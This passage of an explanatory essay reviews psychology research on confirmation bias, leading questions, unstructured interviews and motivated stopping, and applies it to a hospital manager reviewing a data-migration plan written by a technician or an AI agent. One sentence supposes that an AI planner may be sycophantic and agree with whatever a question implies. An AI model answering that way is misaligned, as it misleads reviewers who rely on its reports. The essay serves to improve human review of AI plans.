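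Even among informative questions, people's choices were somewhat one-sided. McKenzie explains that people testing whether the creature is a Glom would rather ask about gurgling than about hula hoops because a Glom would probably say yes to gurgling, though the two questions are equally diagnostic. They also prefer asking about gurgling to asking about exhaling fire, apparently because nearly all Gloms gurgle. Rusconi (2010), in *Search and Evaluation Strategies in Belief Revision*, confirmed the preference for questions that expect a yes. But he found no general preference for questions whose two answers differ in weight, as the answers about gurgling do.

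The bias also depends on which descriptions people have read. Bassok and Trope (1984) gave some participants a description of the trait they were testing for, some a description of the opposite trait, and some both. Only the first group preferred questions about the tested trait, though all three groups preferred the more diagnostic questions. A reviewer is closest to the first group, because a proposal describes how the plan will work and seldom includes a matching description of how it would fail.

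Swann and Giuliano (1987), in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, questioned whether Trope and Bassok had separated the two motives. They asked 56 students to write questions testing for extraversion or for introversion, and then to rate how much they could learn from a person's answers to six of the 1978 questions. Students testing for extraversion rated the extravert questions 4.18 out of 5 on average and the introvert questions 3.72. Those testing for introversion rated the introvert questions 4.13 and the extravert questions 3.63. If questions that fit a belief also seem the most informative, someone looking for informative questions will end up asking confirmatory ones.

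The two sets of results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Trope and Bassok's handwriting charts and Skov and Sherman's list showed how common each feature was under both hypotheses, so people could see how diagnostic a question was. Swann and Giuliano's students had to judge that for themselves, and their judgments were biased toward the hypothesis they were testing. The hospital manager is in the students' position, since nobody will tell her what share of flawed plans have a rollback step.

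A stronger leaning may make this worse. In another of Swann and Giuliano's experiments, 68 students chose eight questions from a list of 20 after reading that a personality test had classified the person as an extravert or an introvert. Students who had heard that the test was extremely accurate chose an average of 4.7 confirmatory questions and 3.3 disconfirming ones. Those who had heard that it was wrong almost as often as right chose 3.9 confirmatory and 4.1 disconfirming. This conflicts with the first investigation in 1978, where certainty made no difference, but the later experiment varied certainty more sharply.

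### How much a yes and a no each prove

Even a reviewer who picks a good question can misjudge the answer. The Glom table shows that a yes and a no to the same question should often change confidence by very different amounts. Starting from 50%, confidence that the creature is a Glom should rise to 64% if it doesn't wear hula hoops and fall to 17% if it does.

Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992), in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, found that people notice such differences too little. McKenzie reports that, with percentages like those for hula hoops, participants put their confidence at 62% after the supporting answer, which is nearly right, and at 27% after the opposing answer, when it should have been 17%. They would hear the supporting answer 70% of the time, so their average confidence after asking would be 51.5%. Asking a question shouldn't change the average,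 so it should stay at 50%. The drift of 1.5 points is small, but it favours the hypothesis and could add up over a long series of questions.

This matters most to the manager when the planner gives an unwelcome answer to an easy question. A no to question A counts against the plan as much as ten yeses count for it. If she treats it as just one bad answer among many good ones, she is making the mistake that Slowiaczek and colleagues describe.

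Rusconi found that people also make the opposite error, sometimes treating two answers as unequal when both carry the same weight. His participants seemed to average their starting belief with the probability of the answer if their hypothesis is true, ignoring how probable the answer is if the hypothesis is false. After a yes to question A, a manager who did this would average 80% and 95% and get 87.5% instead of 82%. After a no, she would average 80% and 5%, get 42.5%, and reject a plan that still has a 57% chance of being sound. But she would hear yes 93% of the time, so asking the question would raise her average confidence from 80% to 84%.

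*Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing* reports that people judged the weight of answers better when they saw each percentage together with its complement, so presenting both may help reviewers. For question A, 95% and 85% look similar, but their complements, 5% and 15%, show that a no is three times as likely from a flawed plan as from a sound one.

### When the reviewer has to invent the questions

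A manager reviewing a proposal usually has no list of questions to choose from. In one respect that is an advantage, because people who write their own questions seldom produce ones like those on Snyder and Swann's 1978 list. Burchell asked 40 students to write nine questions each to test for extraversion or introversion. Independent judges decided that only 2.8% of these took the answer for granted, compared with half of the questions on Snyder and Swann's list. When Burchell had another 40 students choose from a list in which a third of the questions were of that kind, 32% of their choices were too. People don't reliably reject poor questions they are offered, so a reviewer who works from a ready-made list depends heavily on whoever wrote it.

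When people write their own questions, they still lean toward the hypothesis they are testing. Swann and Giuliano had 49 students write five questions for each of two personality descriptions. Those testing for extraversion wrote an average of 3.5 questions about extraverted behaviour, and those testing for introversion wrote 2.3 such questions. But both groups asked more about extraversion than about introversion, so the hypothesis was only one influence on what they wrote. Many of the questions were probably also diagnostic. A yes to "Would you be inclined to liven things up at a party?" would support the extraversion hypothesis, but an introvert can easily say no.

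The harder task for a reviewer is to work out what the answer would be if the plan were flawed. In a similar test, Doherty and colleagues gave each of 155 students one of three problems with the same structure. In one, the student had to work out whether a friend had moved to Street X or Street Y. The friend's house was brick and worth over $100,000, and 81% of the houses on Street X were worth that much. Each student could uncover one more percentage. The useful one was the share of houses on Street Y worth over $100,000, because the likelihood ratio is 81% divided by that share. Across the three problems, only 45 students chose the useful figure. More students, 69, chose the equivalent of the share of houses on Street X that were brick, which was the most popular choice.

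Training in a field may not prevent this. In an earlier study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 65 advanced medical students were given two problems in which they had to decide which of two diseases a patient had. They knew, for example, how common a rash was with the first disease, and could look up one more figure. Only 11 of them asked for the matching figure for the second disease on both problems.

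People don't always use the figures they can see, either. Another 62 students saw percentages for Gloms and Fizos side by side and chose four to convince a sceptical colleague that a creature was a Glom. Of these students, 32 never chose both percentages for the same feature. Doherty and colleagues conclude that people select diagnostic information when a task presents the figures in pairs and makes people choose them that way, but usually don't when they have to pair the figures themselves. They leave open how much harm this habit does outside the laboratory.

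A manager can easily make the same omission. She knows that good plans have a rollback step, so she asks whether this one does and is reassured when it does, without considering how many bad plans also have one.

Having a specific flaw in mind should help. In an experiment by Trope and Mackie that Doherty and colleagues summarise, people wrote diagnostic questions when they had a definite alternative to their hypothesis, but not when the alternative was unspecified. "The plan is flawed" is unspecified, but if the manager thinks "the copy drops the repetition rules", she knows what a flawed plan would look like and therefore what to ask about. However, the 155 students also had a definite alternative, such as Street Y, and most of them still didn't choose the figure that would have let them compare the two. So the manager also has to ask herself what answer she would hear if the flaw existed.

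That may come more naturally to a reviewer than it did to the students, because of her job. According to *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning*, past research suggests that people reason diagnostically more easily when they are choosing between two actions than when they are inferring which of two hypotheses is true. A reviewer has to approve or reject a plan, so she can check whether any answer to a question would make her reject the plan.

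The reviewer will still be guessing at the percentages, and a wrong guess about flawed plans can mislead her. Suppose she believes that only 30% of flawed plans would produce a good answer to question B, but the planner is so fluent that 80% would. The likelihood ratio of a good answer is then 0.90/0.80, or about 1.13, instead of 3. She will be 92% confident in the plan when she should be 82% confident, the same as after a yes to question A.

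## How the wording of a question shapes the answer

The wording of the manager's question also affects how the person who wrote a flawed plan answers. Suppose a technician in the hospital's IT department wrote the plan instead of an AI agent. During the trial copy he noticed some repeating appointments looked wrong, but he hopes to fix them on Saturday and wants the plan approved. The manager could say, "The repeating appointments all copied across, didn't they?", which assumes there is no problem. She could ask, "Which repeating appointments didn't copy across?", which assumes there is one. Or she could ask an open question, "How did the trial copy go?"

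The questions that assume something are leading questions, because their wording suggests the answer the manager expects. The technician knows the same facts whichever question the manager asks, but experiments on people with something to hide suggest he is much more likely to mention the odd appointments in reply to some wordings than others.

### How leading questions mislead

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, describe two ways a leading question can mislead people. Listeners assume that a speaker has grounds for what she says, so they treat the premise of her question as evidence. Respondents also try to cooperate, so they look for an answer that fits the premise, even if it misrepresents them.

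To separate these effects, the researchers recorded four women answering two sets of questions from Snyder and Swann's 1978 list, one suited to a known extravert and the other to a known introvert. Then 155 male students rated the women on seven-point scales, where a higher score meant more extraverted. Some of the men heard only the questions, some only the answers, and some both.

| What the listeners heard | Rating after introvert questions | Rating after extravert questions |
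|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |

Men who heard no recording gave an average rating of 4.40. The same women answered both sets of questions, so differences in personality can't explain the gaps. Listeners who heard only the questions still judged the woman to be the kind of person the questions implied. They could tell that the questions were biased, and the more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their judgments, apparently because they assumed the interviewer must have known something about her. Listeners who also heard the answers noticed no more bias than people who had heard nothing.

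In a second experiment, with 198 men, the researchers told half of them that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the questions from a fishbowl. Among these men, the questions alone had no effect, with average ratings of 4.12 and 4.10. But those who also heard the answers didn't discount them, even though they knew the questions were arbitrary. They rated her 3.81 after introvert questions and 4.76 after extravert ones.

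Respondents rarely challenge a question's premise. Swann and colleagues reexamined 40 of the 1978 interviews and found that respondents had accepted the premise 97% of the time, although about half of the questions concerned a trait they didn't have. Some respondents do reject the premise. When an interviewer asked one very introverted person how to liven up a party, the person replied, "I have never been to a party in my life."

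Suppose the manager asks, "What made the trial copy go so well?" The technician can easily list several things that went right, because almost any trial has some. A hospital director who reads the transcript later may assume that the manager had checked the trial herself. The manager knows she hadn't, but the list may still impress her, just as the listeners were still influenced even though they knew about the fishbowl.

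The effect may be weaker in a plan review. The men in these experiments listened to someone else's interview, whereas Burchell's interviewers asked their own questions and judged people fairly accurately. It is also easy to mislead people about personality, since nearly everyone has been outgoing at some times and shy at others. Swann and colleagues expected people to reject premises about rare traits or specialised knowledge. If the manager asks how the technician verified the repetition rules, and the technician never did, he may well say so.

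A false premise can also affect memory. *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) recounts an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus in which people watched a video of a car on a country road. She asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, though the video showed no barn. A week later, they were more likely than the other viewers to remember one. A question that refers in passing to "the check on repeating appointments" might similarly lead someone to remember a check that nobody made.

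### The tendency to say yes

People also tend to say yes to questions that assume very little. Swann and Giuliano cite an experiment in which people asked mild questions about extraversion, such as "Do you think you are popular with people?", said yes 82% of the time, while those asked mild questions about introversion, such as whether they ever felt awkward, said yes 74% of the time. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, suggest that agreeing can feel polite and save people the effort of thinking a question through.

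Acquiescence matters more when the person asking relies on positive tests. In *Hypothesis Confirmation*, Zuckerman and colleagues (1995) had untrained people question others about their personalities. The questioners mostly asked about features their hypothesis predicted, and the respondents said yes more often than no. The answers therefore tended to support whichever hypothesis the questioner was testing, and the questioners drew conclusions that matched the answers.

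Suppose the manager turns her earlier question about the backup into "Do you know what to do if the backup fails halfway?" The true answer is yes for 90% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones, so an honest yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. If half of the planners who should say no say yes instead, the manager will hear yes for 95% of sound plans and 65% of flawed ones, and the ratio drops to 1.46. If she was 80% confident that the plan was sound before asking, a yes should raise her confidence to 85%, but it will rise to 92% if she takes the answer at face value.

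Acquiescence halves the number of noes for both kinds of plan, so a no is as informative as before, with a likelihood ratio of one seventh, but she will hear fewer noes. If she ignores acquiescence, asking this question will raise her average confidence from 80% to 86%, when it should leave the average unchanged.

Zuckerman and colleagues also found that more diagnostic questions produced a stronger confirmation bias. The same arithmetic can explain this. People draw stronger conclusions from more diagnostic questions, so a false yes misleads them more. If the manager asks whether there is a rollback step, where an honest yes has a ratio of only 1.12, the same amount of acquiescence makes her overconfident by about one percentage point, compared with about seven for the backup question.

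A reviewer can reduce the problem by asking questions that can't be answered with yes. "What happens if the backup fails halfway?" requires a description, so a technician who hasn't thought about it has to invent one or admit that he doesn't know. She can also word some questions so that yes is the unwelcome answer, such as "Could any appointments go missing?"

### Which wording brings out a known defect

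Minson and colleagues compared the three wordings in experiments where the researchers knew exactly what the respondents had to hide.

In one study, 219 people tried to sell a used iPod in an online chat. They had read that the iPod had frozen twice and lost all its music, and they would receive 5% of the selling price as a bonus. The buyer was actually a computer script that asked "What can you tell me about it?", "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" or "What problems does it have?"

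In another study, 101 people at a business school played hiring managers and met a job candidate face to face. They expected a $1 bonus if the candidate accepted the job. They knew from their briefing that junior staff had sued the firm over its culture and that complaints had remained common since. The candidate, who was working for the researchers, mentioned past trouble at the firm and then asked one of three questions: what the culture was like now, whether it was right that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit, or how many there had been.

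The researchers also asked 900 people online to imagine applying for an internship. The question was about taking sick days when well, gossiping about a coworker, or using work time for personal email and social media. In this study, nobody knew how many participants had done what they were asked about.

| Who admitted the problem | Open question | Question assuming no problem | Question assuming a problem |
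|---|---|---|---|
| iPod sellers | 8% | 61% | 89% |
| Hiring managers | 12% | 39% | 100% |
| Imagined internship applicants | 0% | 19% | 28% |

The open questions did very badly. Hiring managers used the freedom to talk about something else, mentioning an average of 1.94 out of three minor attractions, such as free coffee in the lobby and jeans on summer Fridays, compared with 0.66 when the question assumed a problem. Those who had said nothing about the complaints didn't seem to feel that they had lied, since they rated their own honesty about the same whichever question they had heard. The technician might likewise reply to "How did the trial copy go?" with several true and cheerful sentences, and believe that he had answered properly.

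At least in the iPod sale, even a question that assumed no problem worked far better than an open one. "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" is a poor question, but it raises the subject, so a seller who wants to hide a problem has to lie directly. A manager who asks for reassurance about repeating appointments may therefore learn more than one who never mentions them.

Minson and colleagues think the wording affects answers because respondents use it to judge the person asking. On five-point scales, the sellers rated the buyer's knowledge at 2.30 after the open question, 3.19 after the question that assumed no problem, and 3.72 after the one that assumed a problem. Their ratings of the buyer's assertiveness also rose, from 2.83 to 3.34 and 3.78. These impressions statistically explained part of the difference in honesty. A seller who thinks the buyer already suspects a problem has less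 to gain by hiding it.

The assumption may not be the only reason for the large differences. "How many major complaints?" calls for a number and "What problems?" calls for a list, so neither allows a quick yes or no. In the online experiment, the two leading questions had the same form ("you occasionally use work time..., right?" and "you don't occasionally use work time..., right?"), and the gap was only nine percentage points. There was no gap for gossip. Some of those people had nothing to admit, which would also shrink the difference. The experiments didn't include a specific question with no assumption in either direction, such as "How many of this patient's 36 sessions are in the trial copy?"

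### What a clean answer is worth

An admission rate shows how often planners who know about a flaw would still give a clean answer, meaning one that mentions no problem. The likelihood ratio for a clean answer is how often planners with sound plans would give one, divided by how often planners who know about a flaw would. Suppose planners behave like the iPod sellers, and those with sound plans never invent a problem. When the question assumes a problem, only 11% of planners who know about a flaw would give a clean answer, so the ratio is 1/0.11, or about 9. When the question is open, 92% would, and the ratio is only 1.09.

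The table shows how confident the manager should be after a clean answer if she was 80% confident before asking. In the last column, only half of the people who wrote flawed plans know about the flaw.

| Wording | If every author of a flawed plan knows | If half of them know |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 81% | 81% |
| Assumes no problem | 91% | 85% |
| Assumes a problem | 97% | 88% |

Wording matters much less when planners don't know what is wrong. The technician noticed the odd appointments, so a pointed question could get him to mention them. The agent in the original example never looked at repeating appointments, so it knew of no problem to mention, however the question was worded. A pointed question might still prompt a planner to check.

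### Assuming a problem that doesn't exist

Every iPod seller and hiring manager had a real defect to reveal, so those experiments couldn't show whether a question that assumes a problem also produces false admissions. The study by Conrad and colleagues suggests that this is a real risk. In their test of a draft health survey, the interviewer asked after each question how the respondent had understood it. With 41 respondents, the interviewer suggested a specific, deliberately unlikely interpretation. For instance, after a question about how people are judged, the interviewer asked whether the respondent had thought mainly about the judgments of strangers. With 26 others, the interviewer asked who they had pictured doing the judging.

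When the interviewer suggested the unlikely interpretation, respondents on average accepted it as their only one 38.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% in the other group. Including people who mentioned it alongside another interpretation, the figures were 45.2% and 22.8%. People without a bachelor's degree agreed more often (53%) than graduates (31%). Recognising an idea is easier than recalling it, which could explain some of the difference the suggestion made, but Conrad and colleagues doubt that people forgot their own interpretation within moments. The interviewers asked only whether respondents had a certain interpretation, and a question that assumed they did might have produced even more agreement.

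If the manager asks what problems the plan has, a conscientious technician will probably find something to say even about a sound plan. Suppose that 40% of technicians with sound plans name a problem in reply, compared with 89% of those with flawed plans. Hearing about a problem should lower her confidence that the plan is sound from 80% to 64%, which is no reason by itself to reject it. She has to find out what the problem is and how serious it would be. An answer that names no problem would raise her confidence to 96%.

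Such questions can also annoy people. In another online experiment by Minson and colleagues, an imagined interviewer asked 500 participants about either a common misuse of work time (personal email and social media) or a rare one (online gaming). Admissions about email rose from 6.8% when the question assumed the best to 29.7% when it assumed the worst. For gaming, the rates were 1.9% and 1.0%, too close to distinguish. On average, participants rated the interviewer's warmth and competence at 4.85 after an open question, 4.30 after a question that assumed they used email at work, and 3.77 after one that assumed they played games. The hiring managers, by contrast, thought no worse of a candidate who assumed there had been complaints.

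Minson and colleagues recommend questions that assume a problem when problems are common. This advice probably applies to many plans, since a technician is unlikely to be offended by the suggestion that moving thousands of records might go wrong somewhere. But he might object to being asked, "Which of the safety checks did you skip?"

### Interviewers with a good first impression

A reviewer who expects good news may not choose the pointed wording. In Swann and Giuliano's study, students selected questions for someone they believed to be an extravert or an introvert, and their certainty affected both the topic and the wording of the questions they chose. Those who were sure of the person's type chose an average of 2.69 confirmatory questions that took the trait for granted, compared with 1.79 for those who were unsure. The two groups chose about the same number of milder confirmatory questions,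 2.03 and 2.12. Similarly, a manager who is almost convinced may go from asking whether the appointments copied across to asking how soon the clinics can start using them.

Employment interviewers who like an applicant's file start out favouring the applicant, much as the manager does with the technician. In *Confirming First Impressions in the Employment Interview*, Dougherty, Turban and Callender (1994) studied three interviewers at a company who formed an impression of each applicant from an application form and test scores. Coders who listened to tapes of 79 interviews found that the interviewers were warmer toward applicants who had made a good first impression. A review by Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000) adds that the interviewers also did more to sell the company to these applicants and spent more of the conversation describing it. Time spent selling a job leaves less time to find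 out whether the applicant can do it. A manager who has started helping the technician plan the launch party has the same problem.

The study had only three interviewers, so it's hard to know how common this behaviour is. Phillips and Dipboye (1989), in *Correlational tests of predictions from a process model of the interview*, found support for the same general idea in a survey of managers and applicants covering 164 interviews. But neither study assigned the first impressions at random, so a good impression may have been correct. Test scores are real evidence, and it makes sense to sell a job to a strong applicant.

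In a later study of structured interviews, *Initial evaluations in the interview* (2010), candidates who made a better impression during the opening small talk received higher ratings from their interviewers at the end, with a correlation of 0.42. Confirmation bias could explain this, but the early impressions also helped predict a separate interviewer's ratings, so they probably also reflected something about the candidates.

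### Investors questioning founders

Investors often have little past performance to judge a new company by, so they rely heavily on talking to its founders. Kanze, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *We Ask Men to Win and Women Not to Lose*, analysed 1,857 questions that 140 investors asked the founders of 189 startups at a competition in New York between 2010 and 2016. They classified the questions by whether each concerned gains, such as how the company would acquire customers, or avoiding losses, such as how it would keep the customers it had.

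According to the Academy of Management's *Investor biases widen the startup funding gender gap* (2018), 67% of the questions to male founders were about gains. Both male and female investors were more likely to ask women about losses. Most founders (85%) gave answers with the same overall emphasis as the questions. Startups whose founders were asked mainly about gains raised an average of $16.8 million over their lifetimes, compared with $2.3 million for the others.

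Those sums came from many investors over several years, so they don't show what the people asking the questions decided. Only 23 of the founders were women, and the companies may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Kanze and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 194 angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. The investors heard recorded question-and-answer sessions and then divided an imaginary $400,000 among four invented startups. Startups whose founders were asked about gains received an average of $133,259, and those whose founders were asked about losses received $66,741. A founder who answered questions about losses by talking about gains received $81,113, compared with $52,369 for one who kept to losses. A separate group of 106 members of the public made similar choices.

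The angel investors may have treated the questions themselves as evidence, as the men who listened to Swann and colleagues' recordings did. If a partner in the fund asked how big the company could become, they might have inferred that he thought it was promising. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the answers to different questions presumably differed in content too.

The researchers didn't measure what the investors at the competition believed about each founder beforehand. They attribute the pattern to a stereotype of what a successful founder looks like, which would mean the investors leaned in favour of men and against women. For a hospital, the comparable difference is between "How much faster will booking be?" and "How will we keep the appointments we already have?" The technician could answer the first question honestly and in detail without mentioning the dialysis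 patients. An investor has more reason to ask about gains, because a few very large ones can pay for many losses, but the manager has no comparable gain to make up for patients missing their treatment.

### Interrogators who expect guilt

Interrogators usually lean the opposite way. In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) had 52 people question 52 suspects, some of whom had committed a staged theft. Some interrogators believed that most suspects were guilty, and others that most were innocent. Those who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques, pressed harder for a confession, and were more likely to judge the suspect guilty. These effects were especially strong when the suspect was innocent, perhaps because the interrogators mistook honest denials for stubbornness.

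Because the experiment assigned expectations to the interrogators instead of just observing them, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of job interviews. The theft was staged, but Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), reviewing research on police interrogation, note that numerous innocent people have confessed to police and been wrongly convicted.

The manager need not avoid questions that assume a problem. An interrogator who expects guilt is asking a confirmatory question when he says, "Where did you hide the money?" The manager expects to approve the plan, so "Which appointments didn't copy across?" is a disconfirming question for her, and she is unlikely to press an honest technician for a confession she doesn't expect. She would come closer to the interrogator's mistake by asking, "The appointments all copied across, didn't they?"

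She and the technician also differ from the people in Minson and colleagues' experiments, who were strangers of roughly equal status. The technician works for the same hospital, will probably have to deal with her again, and may bear some of the blame on Monday. That could make him more candid, or more reluctant to admit a mistake to someone senior. Auditors who question a company's managers face a similar mixture of familiarity and conflicting interests, so they would be a closer comparison than iPod buyers. An AI planner may also be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the question implies even when agreeing brings it no benefit.

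The manager can ask a question that assumes a problem only if she has one in mind. If she has never thought about repeating appointments, she can ask only the open question, which at least gives the technician a chance to bring them up. When asked an open question, about one in ten of the iPod sellers and hiring managers mentioned the problem.

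## What changes when the reviewer controls the inquiry

When the hospital manager learns nothing from an open question, she can ask another on any subject, and she can approve the plan as soon as she has heard enough. A director who reads the transcript on Monday sees the same questions and answers but did not control the questioning. The manager's control could affect her judgment when she chooses what to look at, interprets the answers, or decides to stop.

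### Choosing what to look at

People who have made a choice tend to keep looking at what they chose. Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*. In their first experiment, 28 people saw two patches of dots for 0.7 seconds each, said which had more dots, and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look again, pressing keys to switch between the patches, before choosing a second time. People spent longer on the patch they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, even though favouring one patch doesn't obviously help in a task that depends on the difference between the two. The longer they looked at the patch they had chosen, the less likely they were to change their minds.

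In a second experiment, with 18 people, the researchers took away this control in one of two sessions. In the free session, people looked wherever they liked, and the results were the same as in the first experiment. In the fixed session, the researchers set the viewing times, and in two-thirds of the trials they showed one patch for three times as long as the other. Seeing the chosen patch for longer in this session had no detectable effect on whether people changed their minds.

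Kaanders and colleagues conclude that one-sided evidence affects a later choice only when people have selected it themselves. They suggest one explanation is that people treat having looked at something as evidence in its favour. Similarly, a manager who asks six questions about the backup because she already likes that part of the plan may come to think the whole plan is better than she first thought.

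But another possible explanation is that participants looked longer at their first choice only because they still believed in it. The fixed session fits this explanation too, since viewing times set by the researchers can't reflect what a participant believes. Kaanders and colleagues replied that if looking only reflected belief, it should strongly predict confidence in the second choice, which it did in the first experiment but not in the second. A few months later, their *Correction* (2022) reported a mistake in how they had standardised the viewing times. The main results survived, but looking longer at the chosen patch now predicted confidence in both experiments, so their reply no longer holds.

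People also changed their minds about equally often in the two sessions, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly. If control made people cling to their choices, they should have changed their minds less often in the free session, but a study of 18 people could easily miss a small difference. The chosen patch stayed highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn people's eyes to it.

Counting dots is very different from reviewing a plan. Nobody answers the participant's questions, and her second look lasts at most seven seconds. Looking longer at a patch gives her a better estimate of how many dots it contains, whether or not that supports her choice, so she is running a positive test and not just collecting reassurance. The link between confidence and one-sided looking is probably the most relevant result for a reviewer. It appeared in both experiments and agrees with Swann and Giuliano's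 finding that students who felt sure of someone's personality asked more confirmatory questions.

### Making sense of the answers

A reviewer also has to interpret the answers, and people can find meaning in answers that have none. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's average grade for a particular semester. Before predicting, they learned the student's previous average and that it was the best statistical predictor. Most then predicted a second student's average from the same kind of background information, without an interview. This is close to a comparison of interactive and static review, though experiments on chat and static displays of AI output are closer.

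The interviews made the predictions worse. Predictions after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions without one. (A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the grades perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all.) An interviewer who ignored the conversation and repeated the previous average would have done better still, at 0.65.

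In 26 of the interviews, the student being interviewed secretly began answering at random after a break halfway through. These interviews allowed only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. The student said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no if they didn't. For example, the answer to "Do you enjoy hard courses?" is yes, but the answer to "Do you enjoy hard subjects?" is no.

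Such answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they have nothing to do with the student's grades. But the interviewers didn't notice anything wrong. On a four-point scale, their average agreement that the interview had provided valuable information was 3.31. The average was 3.00 for interviewers who asked the same kind of question and heard true answers, and 3.12 for those who could ask anything they liked. The differences between the three groups, in both ratings and accuracy, are small enough to be chance.

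Dana and colleagues offer two explanations, which are dilution, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information, and sensemaking, in which people fit almost any set of answers into a coherent story. They describe a job candidate who thought she had arrived five minutes early for an interview. The panel thought she was 25 minutes late, and one interviewer was impressed by how composed she was. Nobody asked a question that would have revealed the misunderstanding, and the panel offered her the job on the spot.

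A manager could easily do the same with an AI agent's answers. If the agent describes the weekend calmly and in detail, she may conclude that it has prepared thoroughly, though it could write just as calmly about something it had never checked. Dilution could affect her too. If she has already learned that only one of a dialysis patient's 36 sessions appears in the trial copy, half an hour of sensible answers about the backup and the timetable may make that fact seem less serious than it is.

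Watching an interview misled people much as conducting one did. Interviewers could steer the conversation toward whatever story they had in mind. To test whether this control was to blame, Dana and colleagues had 64 other students watch recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Half of the recordings contained only random answers. Students who watched those rated the information as highly (3.75 on a five-point scale) as students who watched true answers (3.66). The researchers then told the students that half of the interviews were random and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine. The director who reads the manager's transcript may therefore find the same false reassurance in it.

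Watching an interview didn't make predictions less accurate, however. They correlated 0.28 with the actual grades after a recording and 0.26 without one. The two studies used different interviewees, so comparing them doesn't establish that conducting an interview does harm that watching doesn't. Previous grades were much less predictive for the students in the recordings, with a correlation of 0.37, so people had less useful information to dilute. The first study also had only seven semester averages to predict, so its results could depend heavily on those few students.

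Some evidence also comes from real decisions. In 1979, a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of their training and one postgraduate year, these students had done about as well as those the school originally accepted. People still put a lot of faith in interviews. When the researchers described the grade-prediction task to another 169 students, 57% said they would rather have an interview with random answers than none at all.

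Dana and colleagues recommend against using unstructured interviews for such decisions. That advice would be too strong for reviewing plans, because a reviewer seldom has a single figure that predicts success as well as past grades predict future ones. She can also ask directly about what she needs to know, such as the number of sessions in the trial copy, whereas an interviewer can't reliably learn a student's grades for next semester by asking. But when a conversation consists mostly of weak questions, she may be better off without it.

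### Deciding when to stop

Dana and colleagues suggest that interviewers may keep asking follow-up questions until the answers fit their impression, and then stop.

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this habit in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). The psychologist Daniel Gilbert describes two of their experiments in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. In one, people put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper that would supposedly show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom no change was bad news stared at it much longer before accepting the result.

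In the other experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, each with a piece of information about him. The information was damning, and they could stop as soon as they reached a firm conclusion. Those who liked the student turned over card after card, apparently looking for something good about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about human reasoning, calls the first habit motivated continuation and the second motivated stopping.

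The people with the test strip may have had a better reason to wait than wishful thinking, since someone who feels healthy has grounds to doubt a bad result. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, tried to separate what people hope for from what they think is likely. They had 84 people watch televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judge whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or one that made mostly telephones. People could watch for as long as they liked, and they earned points for a correct judgment. They also gained points for being in one kind of factory and lost points for being in the other, whatever they answered, so they had a reason to hope for one factory but no reason to favor it in their answer.

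People watched fewer items and needed weaker evidence before deciding that they were in the factory they hoped for. They mistook 31% of the bad factories for good ones and 25% of the good factories for bad ones. A second group of 92 people showed the same pattern. The hospital manager wants to replace a slow system, so she has a similar reason to hope the plan is sound.

But a reviewer can stop sooner after good news without being biased, provided her initial leaning is justified. Suppose the manager starts out 80% confident that the plan is sound and wants to be 90% confident either way before she stops. To become 90% confident that it is sound, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.25, and a good answer to question B from earlier ("What happens if the backup fails halfway?") provides 3. To become 90% confident that it is flawed, she needs a ratio of 1/36, which would take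 two poor answers to questions like B.

The trouble starts when the reviewer stops after a good answer but asks something else after a poor one. Suppose she has three questions like B, each of which gets a good answer from 90% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones, and the answers are independent.

If she approves only when all three answers are good, she approves 0.9³, or 72.9%, of sound plans and 0.3³, or 2.7%, of flawed ones. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.729/0.027, or 27. If she instead approves at the first good answer, she rejects a plan only when all three answers are poor. She then approves 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, of sound plans and 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, of flawed ones. The ratio drops to about 1.5, even though the questions are just as good.

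The table shows what would happen with 10,000 plans, of which 8,000 are sound and 2,000 are flawed.

| When she approves | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans rejected | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Share of approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a good answer to a single question | 600 | 800 | 3 | 92% |
| At the first good answer out of up to three | 1,314 | 8 | 1.5 | 86% |
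| After at least two good answers out of three | 432 | 224 | 4.5 | 95% |
| After three good answers out of three | 54 | 2,168 | 27 | 99% |

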